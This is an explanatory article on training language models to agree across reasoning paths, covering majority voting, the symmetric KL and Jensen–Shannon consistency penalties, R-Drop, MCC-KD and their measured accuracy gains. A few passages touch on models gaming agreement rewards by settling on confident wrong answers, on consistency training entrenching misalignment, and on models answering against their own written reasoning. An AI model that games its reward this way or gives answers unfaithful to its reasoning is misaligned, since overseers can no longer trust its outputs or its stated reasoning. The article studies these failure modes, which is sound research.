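# Training language models to give the same answer across different reasoning paths: how the consistency penalty works and when it fails

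## What does it mean to be consistent across reasoning paths, and why train for it?

Consistency regularisation trains a model to make the same predictions when something changes that shouldn't affect them. In a language model that reasons in writing, that change can be in the reasoning path, since the model may work through the same question in several ways and reach different answers. Developers can add a consistency penalty to the usual training objective, a term that grows as those answers diverge. They hope this will make the model both more consistent and more accurate. However, a model can also reach the same wrong answer on every path, so much of the subject concerns when greater consistency improves accuracy.

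### From one question to several answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, while setting it to 0 makes the procedure always pick the most probable token. Models do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A reasoning path is one such chain leading from a question to an answer.

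Every token depends on the tokens before it, so one early random choice can change the rest of the path. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The model has to find the distance between the stops. One path subtracts the first 20 miles and the last 15 from the total and gets 25. Another places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20, which also gives 25. A third subtracts only the first 20 miles and gets 40, which is wrong. The model wrote this faulty path when it took the most probable token at every step.

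Even setting the temperature to 0 does not make answers repeatable, at least on commercial services, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies 30 times each on six tasks. Where they varied the temperature, scores spread about as widely at 0 as at 0.7. But repetition alone accounted for only about 1% of the variance in scores, far less than the difficulty of the questions or the fit between system and task, although roughly a quarter of the variance was unexplained.

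### Two answer distributions

Write x for the question, r for a reasoning path and a for a final answer. Once x and r are fixed, the model gives each possible answer a probability, p(a | x, r). This is the answer distribution for that path. The marginal answer distribution averages over paths, and each path counts in proportion to π(r | x), the probability that the model writes it:

P(a | x) = Σ π(r | x) · p(a | x, r), where the sum runs over all paths r.

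Suppose the model writes only the three paths about Henry, each equally often, and gives the answers these (invented) probabilities:

| Reasoning path | 25 | 40 | Any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 − 20 − 15 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 45 − 20 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 60 − 20 (the slip) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Marginal | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

After any single path, the model is nearly certain of its answer. The uncertainty in the bottom row comes almost entirely from disagreement between paths. A model is consistent across reasoning paths when its upper rows look alike. A real model has far too many possible paths to compute the bottom row exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling, as in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025).

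### Loss, divergence and reward

Training adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, to lower a loss, which measures how bad the model's outputs are. In supervised training, each question comes with a label, the correct answer. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the label. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) writes it for reasoning models as −log p(label | x, r). If the label is 25, the loss in natural logarithms is 0.04 after the first path and 3.0 after the slip. Developers often apply the same loss to the reasoning tokens too.

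Cross-entropy compares a distribution with a label. To compare two distributions p and q with each other, the usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ), where the sum runs over all answers a.

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, so swapping p and q changes the result. It weights each answer by its probability under p, so it is large when q gives almost no probability to an answer that p favours. In the table, the divergence is about 0.005 between the first two paths, 2.8 from the first path to the slip, and 3.9 from the slip to the first path. The consistency penalty usually adds the divergences in both directions, which gives the symmetric KL.

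Reinforcement learning replaces the label loss with a reward. The model writes a complete output, a checking rule or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training directly on consistency. They observe that supervised losses and ordinary rewards both judge each output by itself. A model can therefore give contradictory answers to related inputs without being penalized for the contradiction. A consistency objective scores two or more outputs together.

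### Voting at the time of use

The best-known use of agreement requires no training. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 reasoning paths per question, discarded the reasoning, and returned the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency, though majority voting describes it better. In effect, it estimates the marginal distribution over answers and picks the most probable one, so for Henry's trip it returns 25. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by its path's length-adjusted probability gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, because the model assigned about equal probabilities to its right and wrong paths.

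The method rests on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct reasoning converges, because a problem has one right answer and many routes to it, while mistakes scatter over many wrong answers. They also found that the model tended to be right on questions where its samples agreed more. The hypothesis describes a tendency, with exceptions. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents on hard science problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning models' errors tend to cluster.

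Voting with 40 paths also takes about 40 times as much compute as generating one. On easy problems, the gain from voting has shrunk. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that drawing 15 paths raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 98% to 99.6%, using roughly 15 times the compute. (A second model picked the most consistent answer instead of counting votes.) The study was small, and the model already solved nearly all of the benchmark, so it leaves open how much voting helps on harder problems.

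### Why put agreement into training?

The first reason to train for consistency is to reduce the computation needed to answer each question. If training can make most paths end at the answer the vote would have chosen, one sample can replace many. Wang and colleagues already suggested using voted answers as training data so that a model would need only a single run. Samanta and colleagues add that voting doesn't make the model itself more stable, so every new question requires repeated sampling to average out the instability.

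Several methods now train models for agreement using rewards or preferences. A majority-vote reward uses no labels and gives 1 to each sample whose answer matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prefer its consistent answers over its inconsistent ones. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes related methods that reward low entropy in the sampled answers, meaning that the answers are concentrated on a few values. All of these methods act on the final answers a model samples, whereas the consistency penalty compares whole answer distributions after given reasoning paths, so evidence from these methods applies only partly to the penalty.

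A second reason to train for consistency is that an answer should not depend on how a reasoning path is worded. In *MCC-KD*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied the penalty to reasoning paths while training small models on chains of thought written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They argue that a small model that sees little variety in its teacher's reasoning may copy the teacher's surface style or memorise the training questions. They therefore selected several dissimilar paths for each question and penalised differences between the answer distributions that followed. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus the weighted penalty. They expected the small model to train more stably and generalise better to new problems. This is plausible, because if different solutions must lead to the same prediction, the prediction has to rest on something they share. But that shared element could be the mathematics,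 or it could be a cue in the question that makes the reasoning unnecessary, and the penalty does not specify which.

### An older idea, and three things that can vary

The technique predates language models that reason. It comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training examples have labels. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, passed each image through a classifier several times, with random changes to the image or the network, and penalised the squared differences between the predictions. This penalty needs no labels, because the predictions for an image should agree whatever its class is. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and the rest of the training set unlabelled, the penalty cut the error rate from 5.44% to 0.76%. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised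 Learning Algorithms* (2018) traces the idea to earlier work on "pseudo-ensembles" and describes the form that became standard, which adds a distance term with an adjustable weight to the classification loss.

Sajjadi and colleagues also saw that, without labels, a network can satisfy their penalty with a trivial output, because the penalty only compares predictions with one another. They added a second term that pushed each prediction towards exactly one class.

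*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives a general form for such methods. They perturb one input in two ways, compute a function of the model's outputs or internal states for each version, and minimise the distance between the results. The choice of perturbations matters a great deal.

Variation in a model's predictions can come from noise inside the network. Dropout, for example, switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so the same text gets slightly different predictions. R-Drop, a forerunner of the penalty on reasoning paths, penalises that difference.

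Reasoning paths can differ in the wording of the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that penalises divergence between a model's outputs for every pair of templates expressing the same example. Africa and Mani give an example where one prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and in the other, the user wrongly suggests 14 and asks for confirmation. The model should answer 7 both times.

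In the third case, the prompt stays fixed and the reasoning path varies, as in MCC-KD. Noise and rewording don't change the correct answer, so requiring equal outputs is safe in principle. But a reasoning path can contain a mistake that leads to a wrong answer, as when the path that subtracts only 20 miles correctly concludes 40. Forcing the answer in that row of the table to match the others would train the model to give an answer that contradicts its written reasoning. This would reduce faithfulness, the degree to which the answer depends on the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this conflict by keeping only paths whose final answer matched the label. That filter isn't available when a model trains on its own unlabelled paths.

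### Measuring agreement

A simple measure of reasoning consistency is the share of a model's solutions to a question that give the most common final answer. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, average this share over questions. For n solutions to one question, it runs from 1/n, when every answer is different, to 1, when all are the same. The three paths about Henry score 2/3. The score depends heavily on what the experimenter varies. Across a range of open models, Lai and colleagues found scores above 0.9 when they reordered the worked examples in the prompt, lower scores when they rephrased the problem, and the lowest when they changed its language.

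The formula doesn't include the correct answer. If all three paths had left out the last 15 miles, the score would have risen from 2/3 to 1, but the answer would have been wrong. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate microeconomics problems, five times each at temperature 0, with and without an irrelevant passage in the text. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 0.622 to 0.491, while consistency fell only from 0.878 to 0.869. The study measured consistency slightly differently, by how often the answer changed over the five runs, and temperature 0 favours repetition. Even so, the consistency scores alone would not have shown that the models had lost about a fifth of their correct answers.

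A model can maximize a training objective that rewards only agreement without answering correctly. For example, a model that answers 25 to every question has a consistency of exactly 1. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the consistency term with one that depends on ground truth, to rule out such trivial solutions.

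## How does the symmetric KL penalty work?

The penalty on reasoning paths derives from *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which penalizes the differences that dropout causes between predictions for the same text. R-Drop was designed to fix a mismatch that dropout creates between training and use. Each training step uses a sub-model with some units switched off, but people use the network with every unit on. Ordinary training does little to make the sub-models agree with one another or with the full network.

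### Two passes over the same input

R-Drop runs each training example through the network twice, switching off a different random set of units each time. This produces two distributions, p and q, over the same outputs. For an example with label y, the loss is

L = −log p(y) − log q(y) + α · ½ [ KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) ]

The first two terms are the cross-entropy losses of the two passes. The bracketed expression is the symmetric KL, halved here. The developer chooses its weight α. Training updates the network through both passes, so neither prediction is a fixed target for the other.

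On a German-to-English translation task, R-Drop raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 34.64 to 37.25. When Liang and colleagues kept the two passes but removed the KL term, the score fell to 34.93, so nearly all of the gain came from the penalty rather than from processing each example twice. The score was highest when the penalty's weight, α, was 5, compared with 36.05 at α = 1 and 36.95 at α = 10. For fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, they chose weights between 0.1 and 1. Comparing three passes instead of two made almost no difference.

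They also prove that, for a linear model with normalised weights, the full model's loss differs from the sub-models' average loss by at most c√ε, where ε is the average KL divergence between the predictions of two random sub-models and c is a constant. A small divergence means that the two sets of probabilities are close, so the scores that produce them must also be close, which limits how much dropping units can change the loss. Because of the square root, ε must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound.

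The bound applies only to linear models. It limits the gap between two losses, but both could still be high, so it gives no reason to expect that agreement makes predictions correct. In R-Drop, correctness depends on the label terms.

### From dropout noise to reasoning paths

MCC-KD keeps the form of this loss but varies the reasoning path. Chen and colleagues sampled the paths for their small student models from the teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, at a temperature of 1.3. At 1.0 the teacher tended to repeat the same path, and at 1.5 the quality of its reasoning dropped significantly.

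Chen and colleagues removed paths with wrong final answers but did not check the steps separately, because they found that paths with correct answers usually had correct reasoning. Student models did about equally well whenever more than 90% of the paths were correct, but clearly worse at around 80%, so the researchers kept the rate above 90%.

Even at the higher temperature, many paths were near-duplicates. For example, one question was how much a singer earns in three years from three songs a month at $2,000 each. Three of the teacher's paths had the same steps (36 songs a year, $72,000 a year, then $216,000 in total) with slightly different wording. To remove such repeats, Chen and colleagues split each path into overlapping runs of three words or tokens, called 3-grams. The Jaccard similarity of two paths is the number of 3-grams they share divided by the number of distinct 3-grams in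 the pair. They found the most similar pair, discarded one of the two at random, and repeated this until five paths remained.

This filter compares only wording, so it doesn't detect whether two paths use the same method of solution. For example, "He releases 36 songs a year" and "He releases 36 songs in a year" mean the same thing, but they share only two of seven distinct word 3-grams, a similarity of 0.29. The five surviving paths may therefore be five phrasings of one solution. If so, the penalty teaches the student to ignore phrasing, which is useful but a much weaker result than agreement between different lines of reasoning.

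In each epoch, meaning one run through the training data, the procedure draws two of the five paths at random. The student receives the question with one path and predicts the answer, then does the same with the other. Five paths make ten possible pairs, so over the 12 epochs used for GSM8K a question meets about seven of them on average. The loss is

The training loss is L = L_ce + α · (1/T) Σ [ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) + KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) ], where the sum runs over the T tokens of the answer.

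Here pₜ and qₜ are the student's distributions over its whole vocabulary at answer token t, with pₜ computed after one reasoning path and qₜ after the other. The cross-entropy L_ce covers the reasoning tokens as well as the answer, so the student also learns to write reasoning paths.

Checking answers against the label makes the distributions easier to compare. Two paths that both end in 216000 have the same answer tokens, so their distributions line up position by position. If one path ended in 25 and the other in 40, the developer would have to decide which answer's tokens to use for the comparison. The baseline in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which compares prompt templates, handles longer outputs by averaging each output's distributions over all tokens and then measuring the divergence between the averages. This loses the order of the tokens, so if a model uses a separate token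 for each digit, predictions of 25 and 52 could have the same average and receive no penalty.

Chen and colleagues set α near 0.01 for mathematics and 0.1 for commonsense questions, and report modest gains in accuracy. These weights are not directly comparable with R-Drop's 5, because R-Drop halves the symmetric KL and because the penalty's relative weight depends on how the cross-entropy is scaled. If the cross-entropy is averaged over tokens, as is common in language-model training, each answer token in a 100-token path has a weight of only 0.01, about the same as α for mathematics.

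### The penalty in numbers

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. After one reasoning path the student gives them probabilities p = (0.9, 0.1), and after another q = (0.6, 0.4). In natural logarithms,

KL(p ‖ q) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

The symmetric KL is their sum, 0.538 after rounding. The two lines contain the same logarithms with opposite signs, so they combine into a shorter formula, which Dubey, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Pairwise Confusion for Fine-Grained Visual Classification*, write out for image classifiers:

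J(p, q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · log(pᵢ / qᵢ), where the sum runs over all answers i.

With two answers, the formula becomes simpler still. Write u = log(p₁/p₂) and v = log(q₁/q₂) for the log-odds of answer A after each path, also called logits. Then

J = (p₁ − q₁)(u − v) = 0.3 × (2.20 − 0.41) = 0.538

The penalty is thus the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in logits, so it doesn't measure whether the two paths favour the same answer. In the example, both paths favour A, and the penalty is 0.538. If one path gave A a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.49, they would favour different answers, but the penalty would be 0.0016.

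*Vernier* (2026) applies the penalty to pairs of differently worded questions about cause and effect, and uses the average symmetric KL, G, to bound how often the model's top answer changes within a pair. If the top answer always leads the runner-up by at least γ, it can change on at most a fraction √(2G)/γ of the pairs. With a lead of 0.5 and an average penalty of 0.02, it could still change on up to 40% of them. *Vernier* does not rely on the bound, because near-ties violate the assumption about the lead.

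### Why agreement drifts towards confidence

Training lowers the loss by moving the logits against the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each one. Suppose for now that u and v can move independently. When u changes, p₁ changes at the rate p₁p₂, and likewise for v and q₁. The gradients are

∂J/∂u = (p₁ − q₁) + p₁p₂(u − v) = 0.30 + 0.09 × 1.79 = 0.46

∂J/∂v = −(p₁ − q₁) − q₁q₂(u − v) = −0.30 − 0.24 × 1.79 = −0.73

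A small training step lowers u and raises v in the ratio 0.46 to 0.73. The less confident path moves further because the product of a path's two answer probabilities is largest at 50–50 and shrinks towards zero near certainty. If the steps continue, both paths eventually give answer A a probability of about 0.80, above the midpoint of 0.75.

This drift happens because the same gap in logits produces a smaller penalty near certainty, so a model can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident on both paths. For example, adding 2 to both logits keeps the gap between them at 1.79 but raises the probabilities to 0.985 and 0.917, and the penalty falls from 0.538 to 0.122.

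This calculation is the same whether or not A is right. If A is wrong, the less confident path's probability for that wrong answer still rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The paths can also favor different answers at the start. If one gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the other gives the right answer 0.6, small gradient steps bring both to about 0.74 on the wrong answer. The path that favored the right answer switches because it was less confident.

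When all the paths are equally wrong, the penalty has no effect. If two paths each give the right answer a probability of 0.05, then p = q, and the penalty and its gradients are zero. Only the cross-entropy, which is 3.0 for each path, can correct the mistake.

The penalty can also slow that correction. Suppose training on the label has already raised the probability of the right answer to 0.5 on one path, while it is still 0.05 on the other. The penalty's gradient has a magnitude of 1.19 on the first path's logit and 0.59 on the second's, so it lowers the first about twice as strongly as it raises the second. The cross-entropy raises the first path's logit with a strength of 0.5. If the answer's cross-entropy is counted in full, the penalty would outweigh it at α = 1 and undo some of the progress, but not at α = 0.1. This is one argument for a small weight when many of the student's answers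 are still wrong.

In a real network the logits can't move independently, because the same parameters produce both. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, measured how much this matters in a related setting. They trained models on multiple-choice questions with a majority-vote reward on sampled answers and tried to predict which answer each question would settle on. A formula that reduced the shared parameters to a single scale worked so badly that they had to multiply its step size by 12 to 40. They didn't use a consistency penalty, but training with one also changes shared parameters.

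Sharing parameters can strengthen the drift towards confidence. Suppose that any change to one path's logit moves the other's by 80% as much. In the first example, the confident path's logit then rises by 0.12 for each unit of step size instead of falling by 0.46, and the other path's logit rises by 0.36. The gap still closes, but both paths become more certain of answer A. The 80% is invented, and the real figure would depend on the network and on how similar the paths are.

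### When two paths are nearly certain and disagree

After a written solution, a model often puts almost all the probability on one option. This can be a problem for symmetric KL, which goes to infinity when one distribution's probability for an option approaches zero while the other's does not, as *A family of statistical symmetric divergences based on Jensen's inequality* (2010) points out.

To stop image classifiers from becoming overconfident, Dubey and colleagues penalized differences between the predictions for pairs of images from different classes. With symmetric KL, training diverged unless the weight was so small that the penalty had no effect, so they switched to the squared distance between the probabilities. Their case was unusually hard because the labels pushed each pair's predictions apart while the penalty pulled them together. In MCC-KD, both paths have the same label, so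 the label loss and the penalty can reach zero together. The risk of divergence is greater for unlabelled paths that end in different answers.

The usual alternative is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

For two distributions it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The table compares the two measures. It lists the absolute values of the gradients with respect to each path's logit, again treating the logits as independent.

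| Probability of A after each path | Symmetric KL | Gradients | JS | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.46 and 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.049 and 0.083 |
| 0.5 and 0.001 | 3.4 | 2.23 and 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.137 and 0.003 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 9.0 | 1.07 and 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.023 and 0.023 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 13.8 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.003 and 0.003 |

JS is bounded, but its gradient almost vanishes when two paths are certain of opposite answers, so it corrects the worst disagreements least. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) finds the same effect with two bell curves, where moving their centres from 4 to 6 units apart cuts the JS gradient from 0.069 to 0.006. Symmetric KL's gradient, by contrast, can become large enough to cause overly aggressive updates. In the table, it is largest for an undecided path paired with a nearly certain one, and it pulls the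 undecided path towards the other path's answer.

Chen and colleagues also tuned a temperature inside the KL term, which gave them another way to soften the penalty. The logits are divided by this temperature before being converted to probabilities. A temperature of 2 would change probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.75 and 0.55, and cut the penalty from 0.538 to 0.179.

JS also extends easily to more than two predictions. *AugMix* (2019) compares the predictions for an image and two altered copies with the average of all three predictions. Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, include the label as one of the distributions. They prove that the loss then splits into a term that draws the average prediction towards the label and a term that draws the predictions towards each other, so a single bounded loss can replace the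 separate cross-entropy and consistency terms.

Symmetric KL and JS both treat the two predictions alike. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) chooses symmetric KL partly because neither a question nor its paraphrase should be the target. When one side is more reliable, a one-way KL is an option, and *XFEVER* (2023) tests one that moves predictions on machine-translated text towards those on the original. For reasoning paths, the symmetric form makes sense if the developer can't tell which path is better. The symmetry means only that swapping the paths leaves the penalty unchanged. The more confident path still has more influence on the result, as the gradients show.

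### How a model reads a path, and which paths it writes

The marginal answer distribution depends on how often the model writes each path, π(r | x), and how likely it is to give each answer after that path, p(a | x, r). When the paths are fixed, as in MCC-KD, the penalty acts directly only on p(a | x, r), while a reward for agreement acts on both.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority-vote reward. For each unlabelled question, the model samples 64 outputs to find the most common answer. Training then uses 32 of those outputs and rewards the ones that give that answer. The update applies to whole outputs, so it makes both the majority answer and the reasoning that led to it more probable.

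In the earlier example about Henry's trip, the three paths were equally common, the faulty one concluded 40, and the marginal probability of 25 was 0.65. If a reward led the model to write the faulty path 10% of the time and each of the others 45%, the marginal probability of 25 would rise to 0.86. The faulty path would still end in 40, as its arithmetic implies.

A penalty on the same three paths would change the answers that follow them, but not how often the model samples each path. If the two good paths kept their answers, the marginal probability of 25 would reach 0.86 once the model gave 25 a probability of 0.68 after the faulty path. The accuracy of a single sampled answer would be the same in both cases, but with the penalty, the model would often write a calculation that gives 40 and then answer 25.

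In practice, the effects of the two methods overlap. The penalty changes parameters that the model also uses to write reasoning, and MCC-KD's cross-entropy loss trains the student on the reasoning tokens. A majority-vote reward can also raise the probability of the popular answer after a faulty path. The difference still matters when interpreting accuracy gains, because a majority-vote reward may improve accuracy by teaching the model to write better solutions, which a penalty on fixed paths cannot do directly.

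Even when the model samples the paths itself, the penalty's gradient passes only through the answers, as long as training treats the sampled paths as fixed text. Sampling from the model does mean that the penalty is applied to paths that can include the model's own mistakes.

### Agreeing on a distribution, or on one answer

Symmetric KL is zero whenever all the paths give the same answer distribution, whatever that distribution is. If every path leaves the model split 50–50 between two answers, the penalty is already at its minimum. The drift towards confidence happens only while the paths' distributions differ.

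Rewards for agreement usually keep increasing until all the sampled answers are the same. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, for example, uses the negative entropy of the sampled answers as its reward. An even split between two answers scores −0.69, the lowest possible score with two options, and the reward reaches its maximum of 0 only when all the answers agree.

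Englesson and Azizpour's definition of JS for several distributions shows exactly how the two goals differ. It is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. When the model writes each path equally often, this rearranges to

entropy of the marginal answer distribution = average entropy after each path + JS between the paths

For Henry's trip, the marginal entropy of 0.77 consists of 0.28 from uncertainty about the answer after each path and 0.49 from disagreement between paths. The disagreement part is also the mutual information between the path and the answer. A JS penalty lowers the disagreement but does not directly lower the uncertainty after each path. An entropy reward reaches its maximum only when both are zero.

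A majority-vote reward breaks even exact ties. In the simplest version of Hwang and colleagues' analysis, each answer has its own logit and the model samples several answers at once. If eight samples split four and four, the procedure picks one of the two answers at random as the majority. The update then raises that answer's logit by 0.25 times the step size and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the next round is more likely to favour the answer that was picked by chance. A consistency penalty, by contrast, would change nothing if two paths each gave both answers a 50% probability.

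*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses where this process leads when the reward is combined with a standard KL term of weight β, which keeps the model close to its previous version. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would go to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The paper proves that the probability converges to 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and each update increases its probability. In the limit, the model writes only paths that end in that answer, in the same relative proportions as at the start, so the reward doesn't favour sound reasoning among them.

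Softer rewards share this tendency. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups outputs by meaning and rewards each one in proportion to the size of its group. With a five-to-three split, each output in the larger group earns 0.625 and each output in the smaller group earns 0.375. The minority answer still gets some credit, but training shifts the model toward the majority answer. The paper warns that a model could exploit this reward by settling on confident wrong answers, so it leaves out questions on which the model's answers are too scattered or too uniform.

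MCC-KD also pushes the student towards a single answer, but does so through the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the label has a probability of 1. A majority-vote reward uses the model's own most common answer instead of the label.

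## Does the penalty make models more accurate and more robust?

MCC-KD is the main direct test of the penalty on written reasoning paths. Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on a teacher's reasoning in sixteen combinations of model and dataset, and it was more accurate in all of them, by 1.3 points on average. However, MCC-KD also includes the diversity filter. In the only model where Chen and colleagues tested the penalty separately, it accounted for about one point. Another group later got much worse results with smaller models, including losses of about 20 points.

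### Gains over ordinary distillation

MCC-KD is a form of distillation, in which a small student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. The teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, scored 74% on GSM8K. The students were two sizes of Google's FlanT5 and two of Meta's LLaMA, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. To save memory, Chen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. Training LLaMA-7B on GSM8K still took 24 hours on four graphics cards.

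For comparison, they trained the same students by "vanilla" distillation, which uses the teacher's paths without the diversity filter or the penalty. The table shows the percentage of test questions each student answered correctly, first with vanilla distillation and then with MCC-KD. ASDiv and SVAMP, like GSM8K, contain arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA has five-option questions about everyday situations.

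| Student | GSM8K | ASDiv | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL (3B) | 22.76 → 24.28 | 29.41 → 31.35 | 29.33 → 30.00 | 81.13 → 82.88 |
| FlanT5-XXL (11B) | 33.33 → 33.99 | 48.24 → 48.73 | 51.33 → 52.67 | 84.32 → 84.93 |
| LLaMA-7B | 38.01 → 41.58 | 64.01 → 65.76 | 62.67 → 64.67 | 75.10 → 76.41 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.19 → 48.71 | 68.79 → 69.11 | 68.00 → 68.66 | 78.42 → 78.46 |
| Test questions | 659 | 314 | 150 | 1,221 |

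The largest gain, 3.57 points for LLaMA-7B on GSM8K, is about 24 more correct answers. The smallest, 0.04 points for LLaMA-13B on CommonsenseQA, is less than one correct answer. On SVAMP, each question counts for 0.67 points, so two of the four gains there each come from one extra correct answer.

Most of these differences are too small to mean much individually. A score of 40% on 659 questions has a margin of error of almost four points, although comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise. All sixteen differences have the same sign, which is more persuasive, but they aren't independent results because the students share training data and test questions.

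Chen and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs with different random seeds, but do not report how much the runs varied. All eight SVAMP scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 150. Averages of three runs would usually include some fractions, so some of the scores may come from single runs.

The largest student in each model family gained less than the next largest. Averaged over the four datasets, FlanT5-XL gained 1.5 points and FlanT5-XXL gained 0.8, while LLaMA-7B gained 2.2 and LLaMA-13B gained 0.6. A much smaller student, FlanT5-base with 250 million parameters, also gained little, rising from 6.96% to 7.18% on SVAMP and from 6.87% to 7.23% on ASDiv. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity for reasoning. The method may help most when a student can solve many of the problems but not reliably, though five students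 are too few to establish that.

All four of the larger students beat their teacher, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on CommonsenseQA, where it scored 74.35%. They also beat it with vanilla distillation, so the penalty wasn't the reason.

### How much of the gain comes from the penalty?

To measure the effects of the penalty and the filter separately, Chen and colleagues removed each in turn from LLaMA-7B's training. When they removed the filter, they picked five paths per question at random and kept the share of correct paths the same. They tested the resulting models on development sets, held-out questions that researchers use to choose settings. The table shows how many points of accuracy the student lost.

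| Component removed | GSM8K | ASDiv | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| Diversity filter | 2.12 | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.79 |

On all three mathematics datasets, the choice of paths mattered more than the penalty. This comparison changes only one component at a time, so it separates their effects better than the comparison with vanilla distillation does. On GSM8K, it suggests that the penalty accounts for roughly a third of the 3.57-point gain.

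One point may still overestimate the gain for other student models. LLaMA-7B had the largest overall gains of the four, and Chen and colleagues also used development sets to choose the penalty's weight. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty needs the filter to work, because they did not train a version with neither the filter nor the penalty. It plausibly does, at least in part, because the student's answer distributions will already be close after two almost identical paths, and the penalty will have little to correct.

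These results all measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that MCC-KD makes students more stable, but they don't report how often a student's own sampled paths lead to the same answer before and after training. This matters because the penalty compares the student's answers after paths the teacher wrote, while at test time the student writes its own. The student was right slightly more often, but the experiments don't show whether greater agreement was the reason.

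### Transfer to other benchmarks

Chen and colleagues use "robust" to mean that a student trained on one benchmark also does better on others. They tested the GSM8K-trained students on five other sets of arithmetic problems. The table again lists vanilla distillation first.

| Student | ASDiv | SVAMP | MultiArith | SingleEq | AddSub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-XL | 26.84 → 28.98 | 24.67 → 26.67 | 42.00 → 44.44 | 26.84 → 27.32 | 16.65 → 15.58 |
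| FlanT5-XXL | 47.69 → 49.52 | 39.67 → 38.67 | 78.00 → 77.78 | 46.26 → 47.06 | 37.82 → 39.50 |
| LLaMA-7B | 56.37 → 57.64 | 39.30 → 41.00 | 84.44 → 86.67 | 52.94 → 54.90 | 43.69 → 45.38 |
| LLaMA-13B | 65.18 → 66.45 | 55.34 → 57.33 | 91.11 → 93.33 | 62.75 → 61.45 | 51.38 → 52.10 |

MCC-KD did better in sixteen of the twenty comparisons and worse in four. Three of the losses were about one point each, and the fourth, for FlanT5-XXL on MultiArith, was 0.22 points. Average gains ranged from 0.6 points for FlanT5-XXL to 1.8 for LLaMA-7B, and every student model gained less on average than it did on GSM8K itself.

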